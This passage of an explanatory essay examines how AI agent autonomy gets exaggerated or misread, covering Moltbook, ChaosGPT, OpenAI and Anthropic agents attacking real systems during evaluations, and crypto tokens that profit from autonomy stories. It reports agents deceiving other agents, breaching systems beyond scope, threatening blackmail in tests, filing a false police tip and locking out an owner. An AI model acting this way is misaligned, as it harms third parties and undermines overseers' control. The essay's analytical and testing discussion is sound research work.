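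Some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it, though nobody had programmed them to do this. The alarming headlines left out this result, which was arguably more relevant to safety.

Batra saw the same reaction to Moltbook. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes him as saying that people "want to read in meaning" where there is a mechanical explanation. That explanation differs between the two cases, because practice had changed how the Facebook bots wrote, but the models behind Moltbook's agents weren't being trained while they posted. Batra also noted that these models' training data probably included the 2017 coverage of the Facebook bots.

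### Headlines and corrections

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that expressions presenting AI as a speaker, such as "AI said", became markedly more common in the news after ChatGPT's release. Some increase was inevitable once reporters had chatbots to quote, and the trend doesn't show that readers take the phrase literally.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) distinguishes two features of anthropomorphic language: verbs that people associate with humans, such as "crafting" instead of "producing", and sentences that present the AI as the actor rather than a tool that somebody uses. A headline about agents that "start their own religion" has both features.

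Rewriting every headline to put a person in charge would create the opposite error, understating what agents do on their own. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism, Moltbook's lobster-themed religion, said the agent wrote the theology and built a website while he slept. If that is true, "Man uses AI to start religion" would be wrong too. "Man says his agent started a religion overnight" mentions the owner and makes clear that the claim is his.

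Corrections to the Moltbook stories came quickly. Brown reported Stewart's findings on 2 February, and Kahn and Field did so the next day. But three days later *Fortune*, which had published Kahn's article, ran Huamani's story with its headline about agents plotting to overthrow humans. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) noted that Facebook had issued no statement, so the correction depended on Batra's personal post. An archived copy of The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017) kept its original headline and had a note that gave only the year of publication.

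These examples suggest that a correction often fails to replace the original story, but they don't measure how many people saw the story or the correction. X displays view counts, so someone could compare the views on Stewart's post with those on the screenshots he checked. Corrections can also become exaggerated as they spread. *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes an X user who claimed, without evidence, that half the bots on Moltbook weren't bots.

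### When a rare post is worth sharing

Very rare behaviour can still matter for safety. If one agent in 10,000 locked its owner out of their accounts, 150,000 agents would produce about 15 such cases, and a description of typical agents would miss them all. Kahn notes that if an agent that can use tools acts out a science fiction plot on somebody's computer, the damage is real whether or not the agent "meant" anything by it.

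One widely shared story described such a lockout. According to the story, an owner told an agent named sam_altman to save the environment. The agent then flooded Moltbook with long comments urging other agents to be brief, and locked him out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. Kat Woods, who publicised the story, saw a screenshot of the agent announcing the lockout but couldn't find the original post. She asked the owner whether it was a hoax and had received no reply. *Welcome to Moltbook* guesses that it began as a joke and got out of hand.

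If the lockout happened as described, it deserves attention, however unusual it was. The owner could support the story by publishing his instructions, the agent's command log and the login records for his accounts. Without them, readers can't conclude much from it. Stewart is similarly cautious about the site as a whole. He told Field that AI scheming is a real concern, but that Moltbook is "not a very clean experiment" for observing it, because people can direct their agents with prompts.

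Anyone who shares a striking post should therefore link to the original, save an archived copy and include the messages that came before it. They should also say how they found it and roughly how many posts they looked through. The agent's owner can add the persona file, recent instructions and whatever triggered the post, and should disclose any product that benefits from the attention. A reporter who has only a screenshot can say so in the caption.

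## Prompted role-play, emergent goals and how to tell them apart

Even a genuine screenshot of the whole thread doesn't show that an agent has the goal it announces. If an agent writes on Moltbook that machines will outlast humanity, it may be working towards that outcome, or it may be playing a character suggested by its persona file or the thread. Finding out who typed the post wouldn't settle this, because an agent can start playing a villain without anyone telling it to when a conversation moves in that direction.

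### How role-play works

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a system that continues a piece of text plausibly. To turn a model into a chatbot, a developer puts a hidden description of a character, usually a helpful assistant, before the conversation. The model then produces what that character would probably write next. Every message becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a user can gradually move it into a different character, on purpose or by accident. The possible characters come from the model's training text, which includes many stories about an AI that attacks people to protect itself.

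Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones and names a suitable object at the end, without having picked one at the start. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. An agent that describes its secret plan may likewise describe a different plan if someone regenerates its reply.

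A statement of intent is therefore weak evidence of a goal, because an agent without the goal might easily have written the same thing. Suppose that, in threads about AI rebellion, 60% of agents with a hostile goal would announce it, and 40% of agents without one would write something similar in character. An announcement would multiply the odds of a hostile goal by only 1.5, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1.5 to 1,000. The same announcement in a thread about bread recipes would be stronger evidence, unless the persona file contained an instruction to make it.

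In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues point out that most characters who call themselves "I" in the training text are human, with human fears and a wish to stay alive. A model that continues this kind of dialogue can easily reproduce that wish when it writes as "I".

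They wrote about base models, which have only learned to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after further training. Public agents mostly run on models that have had a lot of further training, which can create tendencies that appear under many different prompts.

Role-play can also do damage. Anthropic's Claude models threatened blackmail in some tests, and the company now believes the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This supports the role-play account, but an agent playing a part can still hurt people if it has an email account or, like MJ Rathbun, can publish an attack on a programmer.

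### ChaosGPT

A person openly assigned ChaosGPT its role. In April 2023, a user gave Auto-GPT, an early program for running a language model in a loop, goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes ChaosGPT as a modified version of Auto-GPT running on GPT-3.5. The user chose "continuous" mode, so the program was meant to keep running until it achieved its goals.

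Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb and decided to tweet about it to attract followers with similar interests. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent answered that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it, but the plan failed and ChaosGPT went back to searching. At that point, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

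ChaosGPT came up with the subgoals of tweeting and deceiving another agent without being told to, but the user set its final goal. Someone who saw only a screenshot of its tweet about humans, "we must eliminate them", would not know that. If the user had given it a harmless goal, the same program would presumably have pursued that instead.

The poor results don't show that the instruction was harmless, because GPT-3.5 was a weak model by current standards and a modern agent that accepted the same goals could do far more.

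### Where Moltbook's viral themes came from

ChaosGPT's user published its instructions, but outsiders can't see what owners on Moltbook told their agents, so Li looked for indirect evidence. He chose six themes, searched for keywords linked to each and found the earliest matching post or comment. He then checked how regularly its author posted, and compared the theme's share of content before the site went offline and after it restarted.

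| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall after the restart | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold (10.2% to 4.0%) | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold (0.51% to 0.18%) | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold (0.43% to 0.06%) | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold (17.2% to 4.4%) | Suggested by Moltbook |
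| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold (0.75% to 0.48%) | Unclear |

The first match for consciousness came on 28 January at 19:25 UTC, the day Moltbook opened. Cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism followed on 29 January, and the first anti-human post appeared at 01:01 on 30 January. Li emphasises that none of the six themes began with a clearly automatic agent.

His rule for attributing themes to people was loose. A theme counted as probably human if either its first poster posted at irregular times or its share more than halved after the restart. The anti-human manifestos qualified only because their share fell.

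#### What an irregular first poster shows

Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the first post, since skipped checks and outages can make an automatic agent irregular too. Chance could also have produced this pattern of first posters. Of the agents Li classified, 54.8% were irregular and 15.3% were automatic. Four drawn at random would include at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time, and no clearly automatic one about 51% of the time (0.847^4).

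The first post to match a theme's keywords isn't necessarily where the theme began, either. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Consciousness keywords appeared in 14,783 posts and comments. Even if a person wrote the first of these, other agents could have reached the subject independently, because many ran on the same models and Moltbook suggested discussing life as an AI.

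Li also used writing style to judge who wrote some of the posts. He thought Crustafarianism's founding post, which announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", was typical of human humour. But two copies of Claude had already invented an absurd religion in the Infinite Backrooms, so the post's style can't show whether a human wrote it.

#### What the falls show

The drop in anti-human posts from 0.43% to 0.06% is the most striking of these results. Li reasons that themes that depended on people's effort faded because owners had to reconnect their agents after the restart. However, of the 629 agents he had labelled autonomous in the first period, 474 (75.4%) also never posted in the later one, so the drop may simply reflect a few agents with hostile persona files staying offline.

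The other declines are hard to reconcile with his explanation. He attributes the 3.9-fold drop in the phrase "my human" to an interruption in Moltbook's suggestions, so he accepts that a large drop can have another cause. Crypto keywords fell 2.5-fold even though promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total and he describes promoters as the people quickest to return.

Following individual agents would be more informative. If agents that had posted anti-human manifestos returned and posted about other subjects, their owners might have stopped prompting them, but if they never returned, the fall in such posts would be little evidence of who had been writing them. On present evidence, people may well have started several of these themes, but Li's claim that people overwhelmingly drove them is much too strong.

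### Power-seeking posts and the people who may have written them

In *Humans on Moltbook*, Propensity Labs tried to identify human authors from the writing itself. The group had already flagged 93 of Moltbook's 1,000 most popular posts as power-seeking. It estimated that people had probably written 54 of those 93, or 58%.

The same method attributed most of the power-seeking posts to people, but it also attributed about two-thirds of all 1,000 posts to them, so human authors were slightly under-represented among the power-seeking posts. By these labels, roughly 8% of human posts and 12% of AI posts were power-seeking, so Propensity Labs also reports that AI was 1.43 times as likely to produce them. With so few flagged posts, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if every label were correct.

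The labels are also doubtful. A language model's judgement of style, structure, "emotional authenticity" and specific detail made up 70% of each score, and text statistics, such as variety in vocabulary and sentence length, made up the other 30%. Propensity Labs reports no check against posts whose authors were known. It acknowledges that a person could paste in chatbot text or tell an agent to seek power, both of which a style-based classifier would miss.

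The method may also be partly circular. Propensity Labs attributes some flagged posts to AI because they discuss the author's own reality, use terms such as "Cognitive Cycles" or come from an account named "swarms". A person pretending to be an ambitious AI would also write like this. If the classifier treats AI themes as evidence of AI authorship, and power-seeking posts on Moltbook tend to have those themes, it will attribute too many of them to AI. The 58% figure could easily be too low or too high, and it doesn't measure how many posts people asked their agents to write.

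### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute everything an agent does to a person. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had taken unintended actions on outside systems during training, evaluation or internal use. Headlines described the agents as independent or rebellious, including PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) and The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), which carried the summary "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Critics replied that people had set up the tests and failed to contain them.

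#### What people had asked for

OpenAI's best-known incident happened in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave the agents very hard exercises and reduced the safeguards it applies to public products. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another, but they communicated, got online and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

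Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during an exercise where its task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Nobody asked Claude to attack a real organisation, but Anthropic later disclosed that none of the prompts specified which systems it was allowed to target.

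Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). This looks like role-play, since tip forms are meant for witness accounts and the model wrote one, but the result was a false report to a real police department.

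#### What the critics establish

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against OpenAI. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. After another alert in June, staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI paused the evaluations after a more serious alert in early July, then resumed them days before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know what the other team had seen.

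This shows that OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach, but not that anyone told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Nguyen and colleagues go further and describe model outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". That is true of all software in a broad sense, but it doesn't distinguish an action somebody ordered from one nobody expected.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, discusses a separate group of incidents, in which agents with mundane data-collection tasks turned to hacking when they got stuck. He argues that "rogue" implies breaking a prohibition, and that OpenAI hadn't prohibited its agents from hacking. His evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of the agents' internet use. Altman didn't say in the post whether OpenAI had banned hacking, so it can't support Higgins's conclusion.

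OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident contradicts the idea that no restrictions existed. One agent reasoned that its target was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, allows that the restrictions may have been badly designed, which is more plausible. He also points out that METR's report on its investigation of the incident didn't cover how effective the safeguards were, so outsiders largely depend on OpenAI to describe them.

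#### What the companies establish

The companies' reports show that agents chose harmful steps without being instructed to, but most of those steps served an assigned task. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward making the same point: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Anthropic similarly found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond the exercise.

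Woodward's July description fits only some of OpenAI's agents. The company's August report added that some had stopped working on their own exercises and started gathering access and information for the group. They also adopted goals from one another. In one case, when an agent hesitated over whether an action was allowed, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The operator hadn't set these goals, and the agents hadn't each invented them independently.

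The agents' talk of being a "swarm" is weak evidence of this, because swarms are common in science fiction. Their work on other agents' problems is much better evidence. OpenAI also found that training reinforced a related tendency, cheating by probing its systems, and made it more common. Such a tendency could persist even without a villainous character in the prompt.

"Rogue" is therefore a poor description of an agent that cheats on its assigned exercise, though it is more accurate for one that abandons the exercise. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still treats the behaviour as serious. A fair headline might be "OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions, after company missed warnings".

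### Tests for role-play

Anthropic's investigation shows why an agent's explanation of its own behaviour needs testing. In July, the company attributed the attacks to Claude's belief, stated repeatedly in its reasoning, that the internet it could reach was simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The researchers restarted the runs from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief about whether the systems were real therefore explained little of what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Both models had justified their actions, but only the reruns showed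 which facts affected what they did.

An operator can test a public agent in a similar way:

| Test | Result that points to role-play | Result that points to a stable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prompt that suggested the goal | The agent drops the subject | The agent returns to it unprompted |
| Change the persona | The goal changes with the character | Several characters pursue the same goal |
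| Repeat the run | The agent announces different goals | It usually pursues the same one |
| Make the goal costly | The agent talks but does its assigned work | It gives up time or reward to pursue the goal |

Removing the prompt means removing every suggestion, including the persona file, the site's checklist, old memories and leading replies. If an agent still writes about machine rule, the theme may come from the model's training. This result would rule out the operator's instructions as the cause, but it wouldn't prove the agent had a goal. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of Szeider's open-ended runs, but a habit of talking about a subject is different from trying to bring something about.

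Changing the persona or the audience can also expose an agent that adapts its story. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a car-selling agent that lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Neither buyer alone can detect the lie, but a tester who plays both can compare the answers.

One run is rarely enough to show how a model tends to behave. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack in one run after identifying the target as real, which looked like good judgement, but it continued in most of the reruns. Even 20 runs can miss a behaviour. If it occurs in 14% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it will appear in none of the 20.

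An agent's actions are more informative than its talk, particularly when it has to give something up to take them. A tester could give an agent that preaches machine solidarity a paid task and a limited number of steps, then let it use some of those steps to help another agent. In its own tests, Anthropic looks for concrete acts that researchers can count, such as altering records or hiding a code change. Even a sacrifice doesn't rule out role-play, because a model can also act in character. But if the agent keeps making the same sacrifice under several personas, whether it is role-playing makes little practical difference to the people it affects.

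A weakness of testing is that the agent may treat the test as a game. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because the setting was in fact simulated, Anthropic was cautious about predicting what the models would do in a real one.

Most of these tests need the agent's files, so the operator has to run them. Anyone who announces that an agent developed a goal by itself could run 20 copies with the persona file and 20 without it, and publish both sets of results.

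## Crypto tokens and other rewards for exaggerating autonomy

An operator who tests an agent's supposed goal and finds that it was role-play may lose money by publishing the result. Many public agents have a crypto token, which can become more valuable when people believe that the agent acts alone. Anyone who holds the token, including strangers to the operator, has the same financial interest in that belief.

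### How a token turns a story into money

People can launch a token for an agent on Pump.fun, a site for creating memecoins, without permission from the agent's operator. On Virtuals, which hosts agents with tokens, a new token starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. Once buyers have put in enough money, trading moves to a liquidity pool, a shared fund of the token and a second currency that lets anyone swap one for the other.

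Insiders profit from a rising token price because they can buy early, when tokens cost very little, or receive tokens that the project reserves for its team. Promoters may also send tokens to the agent's wallet, which gives its operator a reason to want a higher price. By late October 2024, promoters had sent Truth Terminal more than 300 different tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compared the wallet to a billboard, because people who looked it up would see each token's name.

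A memecoin needs a story that sets it apart from millions of others. Claiming that an AI created or trades the token works well because the claim is novel and hard to disprove. The story attracts buyers, the price rises, and early holders can sell. A memecoin earns no income, so their profit comes from later buyers. A false story works as well as a true one if buyers believe it until the early holders have sold.

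### GOAT

An anonymous creator launched GOAT on Pump.fun on 10 October 2024, a few hours after Truth Terminal's post about Goatseus Maximus. According to Unchained, Ayrey then told the bot, "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin" ("degens" are reckless traders), and the bot endorsed the coin. Ayrey didn't ask for an endorsement, but he raised the subject, which weakens The Information's report that the bot promoted GOAT without his prompting.

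GOAT's price began rising sharply on 15 October, when an X account that posts warnings about AI wrote that Andreessen had paid to help an agent "escape into the wild" and that the agent had now spawned a coin. The price had doubled by the end of the day, as other users wrongly wrote that the bot had created the coin itself. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes Ayrey's correction that the bot "didn't actually make it".

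The doubling suggests that the false claim raised the price but doesn't prove it, since the same posts also made a large audience aware of the coin. The coin's rise after the correction is more informative. GOAT was worth about $300 million that week, and Blockworks soon reported that Ayrey approved the bot's posts, yet the coin still climbed to $1.3 billion in November. Either most buyers missed the corrections or they didn't much care who had made the coin.

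Fortune (2024) reported that GOAT's market value had dropped to $510 million by 19 December. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page most recently listed it at $14.1 million, with the token's price 99% below its high of $1.35.

Ayrey said he kept his own stake "deliberately low". Blockworks put it at about 0.3% of the supply, split between his wallet and the bot's, and reported that other people had given him all of it. But 0.3% is about 3 million tokens, which would have been worth $4 million at the highest price. So even an operator who invested nothing and corrected the story could benefit greatly from that story.

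The bot also got credit for trades that Ayrey made. In January 2025, he announced that he had sold much of the wallet's Fartcoin, a memecoin whose name came from a chatbot. CoinGape reported that Truth Terminal had "dumped" Fartcoin, and that GOAT rose 16% in a day after the news.

### What one viral post is worth

In the week when Unchained put GOAT's total value at $268 million, a 1% holding, or 10 million tokens, was worth $2.68 million. If a viral post had doubled the price, the holder would have gained another $2.68 million on paper.

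The holder couldn't collect that much, because market value multiplies the latest price by every token in existence, and few buyers are waiting at that price. GOAT's two busiest pools held about $5.6 million. Pools like these normally hold equal values of the two currencies, so about half would have been GOAT and half SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Ignoring fees, a seller receives:

payout = D × q ÷ (T + q)

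D is the dollar value of the SOL in the pools, T is the number of GOAT tokens in them, and q is the number sold. As buyers push the price up, they add SOL and remove GOAT, so both D and T change.

| | Before the post | After the price doubles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of one token | $0.268 | $0.536 |
| Paper value of 10 million tokens | $2.68 million | $5.36 million |
| SOL in the pools (D) | $2.80 million | $3.96 million |
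| GOAT in the pools (T) | 10.4 million | 7.4 million |
| Payout for selling all 10 million at once | $1.37 million | $2.28 million |

The post therefore adds about $0.9 million to what the holder can collect, roughly a third of the paper gain. The sale would also cut the price by 82%, to just under 10 cents, reducing the value of every other holder's tokens.

The holder could probably get more than $0.9 million. Traders exchanged $120 million of GOAT a day, some of it outside these two pools, and the holder could spread the sale over several days. But the excitement might fade by then, and other traders might notice large sales from one wallet and rush to sell first. Even so, $0.9 million is a large reward for one post that makes an agent sound more independent than it is.

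### ai16z and its AI fund manager

Two weeks after GOAT appeared, the developer Shaw Walters launched ai16z, an investment fund with its own token. A chatbot modelled on Marc Andreessen would supposedly run the fund, whose name imitated a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen's firm. Andreessen posted about the chatbot, and the token's total value briefly reached $96.6 million. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reported that the fund itself held only about $1 million, mainly in another of Walters's tokens.

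The project gave conflicting accounts of what the AI did. ElizaOS's *Introducing ai16z* (2024) promised "a high degree of autonomy" even in the fund's early stages. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that the fund's page described it as "fully managed" by the chatbot, but that people were doing the trading.

The project's own notes support Protos. ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), a summary of a public question-and-answer session held three days after the launch, describes the agents as still on test servers and developers' computers. The team planned to test the technology, then practise with imaginary money, and only then trade real assets, with full autonomy as a goal. The notes made clear that the AI wasn't yet managing the fund, but anyone who read only the fund's page would have been misled.

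People also ran the fund's publicity. A week after the launch, ElizaOS (2024) noted that "partners" now managed the project's X account. One investor who had held 16% of the tokens gave more than two-thirds of that stake to pay for development and reward creators.

Walters released the software behind the fund as ElizaOS. It puts information such as prices and wallet balances into a language model's prompt, the model picks an action, and a plug-in carries it out. Trading requires an optional plug-in, so some ElizaOS agents can't trade. The ElizaOS developers later told researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Models have improved greatly since then, but the developers' view is good evidence about the agents that buyers were paying for in 2024 and 2025.

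### Virtuals, aixbt and Zerebro

Virtuals let people create an agent and its token together. By January 2025, users had launched more than 15,000 agents. The most successful was aixbt, which posted research and tips about crypto. cryptonewz (2025) reported that aixbt had 400,000 followers on X and a token worth $650 million. Aixbt gave advice rather than managing a fund, and its wallet held $3,393 at the end of November 2025.

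That last figure comes from Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, who examined ten leading investment agents, including aixbt and ai16z. Only three actively traded pooled money. The researchers could inspect the transactions of four projects, but couldn't confirm that any of them traded without a person's approval. People at Virtuals told them that most of its agents made only basic connections to other services and that few were advanced.

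Zerebro, another agent with a token on Solana, attracted 222,433 holders. It was one of two projects in a related analysis whose holders had a combined profit in early 2026, although 66% of individual wallets had lost money. Holders' profits are weak evidence about an agent's abilities, because the holders bought its token rather than a share of its trades.

Virtuals could earn money whether or not any particular agent was capable. Buyers needed its own token, VIRTUAL, to buy an agent's token, so interest in any agent created demand for VIRTUAL. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists VIRTUAL at $409 million, about 90% of the total value of the 13 projects in its list. It also reports that most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million and that many others had disappeared from the market. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) collected 1,837 listings of AI tokens and discarded 545 because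 they weren't trading at its cut-off date.

### Moltbook's memecoin and minting posts

A coin called MOLT appeared alongside Moltbook in January 2026. Cryptonewz (2026) reported that somebody launched it through Bankrbot, the program that had created Grok's token, and that Moltbook's X account seemed to interact with the coin and claim its trading fees. In *What is Moltbook?*, DL News couldn't confirm any connection between the coin and the site's team. If the team received the fees, it had a financial reason to encourage excitement about its agents.

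MOLT rose from about $8.5 million to $25 million within about 20 minutes of Andreessen's X account following Moltbook's, according to ChainCatcher's *Data*. It was then up about 1,800% in 24 hours. Some reports give a rise of more than 7,000%, which is consistent with the later peak of $93 million. A rise of 1,800% to roughly $24 million implies a starting value of $1.26 million, and the peak was about 74 times that.

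Andreessen's follow didn't include any claim that the agents were independent, so the jump shows how much a famous investor's attention was worth, but the effect of the autonomy story remains unclear. His attention had also preceded the rise of ai16z.

| Coin | Peak value | Later value | What the agents demonstrably did |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GOAT | $1.3 billion | $14.1 million | One agent suggested the name and endorsed the coin |
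| ai16z | $2.7 billion | About $305,000 (disputable) | One agent chatted; trading was still a plan at launch |
| MOLT | $93 million | About $1.4 million | Agents posted on the site that gave the coin its name |

The latest figure for MOLT comes from Zerion's *Moltbook (MOLT)*. The latest figure for ai16z comes from The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* and may leave out tokens that holders had exchanged for a replacement.

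MOLT was part of a much larger rush to create tokens. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reported that people and programs created 21,870 tokens on one launch site, Clanker, on 2 February. A related service let bots on Moltbook launch their own tokens and collect trading fees. It had produced over 8,600 tokens and $1.3 million in fees, about $150 per token. An agent could issue the launch command, but its operator could have told it to, and could usually take the money afterwards.

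Tokens changed what people saw on Moltbook itself. The minting messages that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in its main forum were automated attempts to create new units of a token. A typical one contained only a protocol's name, the instruction "mint", the ticker "claw" and the amount 100. There were about 533,000 of these messages, making up 64.1% of the forum's posts and 41% of all posts collected from the site.

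A short script can send these posts, so they are poor evidence of what agents choose to discuss. At Moltbook's nominal limit of one post every half hour, an account could claim 4,800 units a day. Anyone who expected those units to become valuable had a reason to keep posting, and the posts made the supposed society of agents look much busier than it was.

### Who made money

Yu and colleagues also calculated profits and losses for 925,323 wallets that held the tokens of 11 agent projects on Solana, including GOAT and ai16z. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company, so they had no obvious reason to make the market look bad.

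By the end of February 2026, holders had lost a total of $191.7 million, counting both completed sales and tokens they still held. About 28% of wallets had made money and 62% had lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore roughly $2.2 billion and total losses $2.4 billion, so the tokens mostly moved money from some holders to others.

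The total loss of $191.7 million is a poor guide to how a typical holder did, because most holders lost very little and a minority lost a lot. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets shows that Aiccelerate DAO's holders, with fewer than 10,000 wallets, lost about $166 million. Holders in the other ten projects lost about $26 million combined. The median loss was $3.93 for ai16z and one cent for GOAT.

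Yu and colleagues see the concentrated profits as consistent with early insiders taking most of the money. That is plausible, but wallet records don't identify insiders, and an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens in one wallet. The method may also understate what insiders made, because it counts a gift of tokens as a purchase at that day's price. If a founder received $1 million of free tokens and sold them immediately, the calculation would show no profit.

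The study didn't test whether claims of autonomy moved prices. The tokens peaked within a few weeks of one another and fell 93% on average, while SOL fell 54% from its own peak. This suggests that a shared craze affected prices more than anything a particular agent did.

A better test would collect many claims about agents' autonomy and corrections to those claims, with exact times, and compare each token's next hour of trading with that of similar tokens. Corrections would be especially useful because they bring a token more attention, but its price should still fall if buyers were paying for autonomy.

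### Lawsuits and regulators

In April 2026, investor Gorka Pikabea filed a proposed class action against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others, alleging that they had marketed ai16z as an autonomous fund while insiders controlled it. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* also describes an allegation that a partner's wallet sold tokens just before an announcement by Walters. When the project replaced ai16z with a new token in late 2025, it allegedly gave existing holders only 60% of the new supply and reserved 40% for insiders.

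The complaint's claims about autonomy rely at least partly on Protos's 2024 report, so the two aren't independent evidence. The complaint also identified 3,945 wallets with losses, a small fraction of the roughly 215,000 that Yu and colleagues' figures imply.

The case ended without a ruling on any of this. By August 2026, the project had given its remaining funds to a group of holders in a settlement. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) quotes Walters calling the claim "ridiculous" and saying the project couldn't afford to fight it. The settlement doesn't show whether he did anything wrong.

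The SEC's cases from autumn 2026 concern simpler alleged frauds. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that in one, promoters impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people, partly by offering AI trading signals that never existed. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the losses across the schemes at more than $15 million. Proving that an AI never existed is easier than proving how much help a real agent had, so these cases give little guidance on where exaggeration becomes illegal.

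### Rewards without a token

Operators can profit from exaggerating autonomy even without a token. Yu and colleagues counted $1.87 billion of venture funding for AI-related crypto companies over 16 months, an average of about $8 million per round. That total includes companies that supply computing power and data, and it doesn't show how many investors cared about autonomy. Prosecutors say Nate's investors asked about it and got false answers.

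Venture investors can question a founder privately, demand records before paying and sue afterwards. They usually can't resell their shares within minutes, so they have some reason to check whether the product works. A token buyer often deals with an anonymous seller and may plan to resell the same day, in which case the story only has to be believed until then. Tokens also let outsiders profit from a story they didn't help create, as somebody tried to do after MJ Rathbun's attack on a programmer.

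Followers and press coverage can also lead to money, but less directly than tokens do. Truth Terminal went from a few dozen followers to 113,000 within months, and Moltbook's X account had 217,000 within days of the site's launch. An operator can use an audience like that to find investors, customers or a job. Meta now owns Moltbook, though a buyer may value a site's technology or staff as well as its publicity. Someone who wants only followers may also exaggerate, but they have less to lose from a correction than someone holding a million dollars' worth of tokens.

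### What public payment records can and cannot show

Defenders argue that tokens pay for experiments that banks and grant-makers would ignore. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* suggested that memecoins might help with AI's shortage of revenue because they "turn attention into money". For example, a stranger launched a coin named after an agent built by Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation, and directed all the coin's trading fees to the agent. Those fees could fund the agent's work.

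ElizaOS is a stronger example because other developers could use the software without buying a token. But the token eventually became a burden. After the settlement, Walters announced that he would continue the open-source work and never again attach a token to it.

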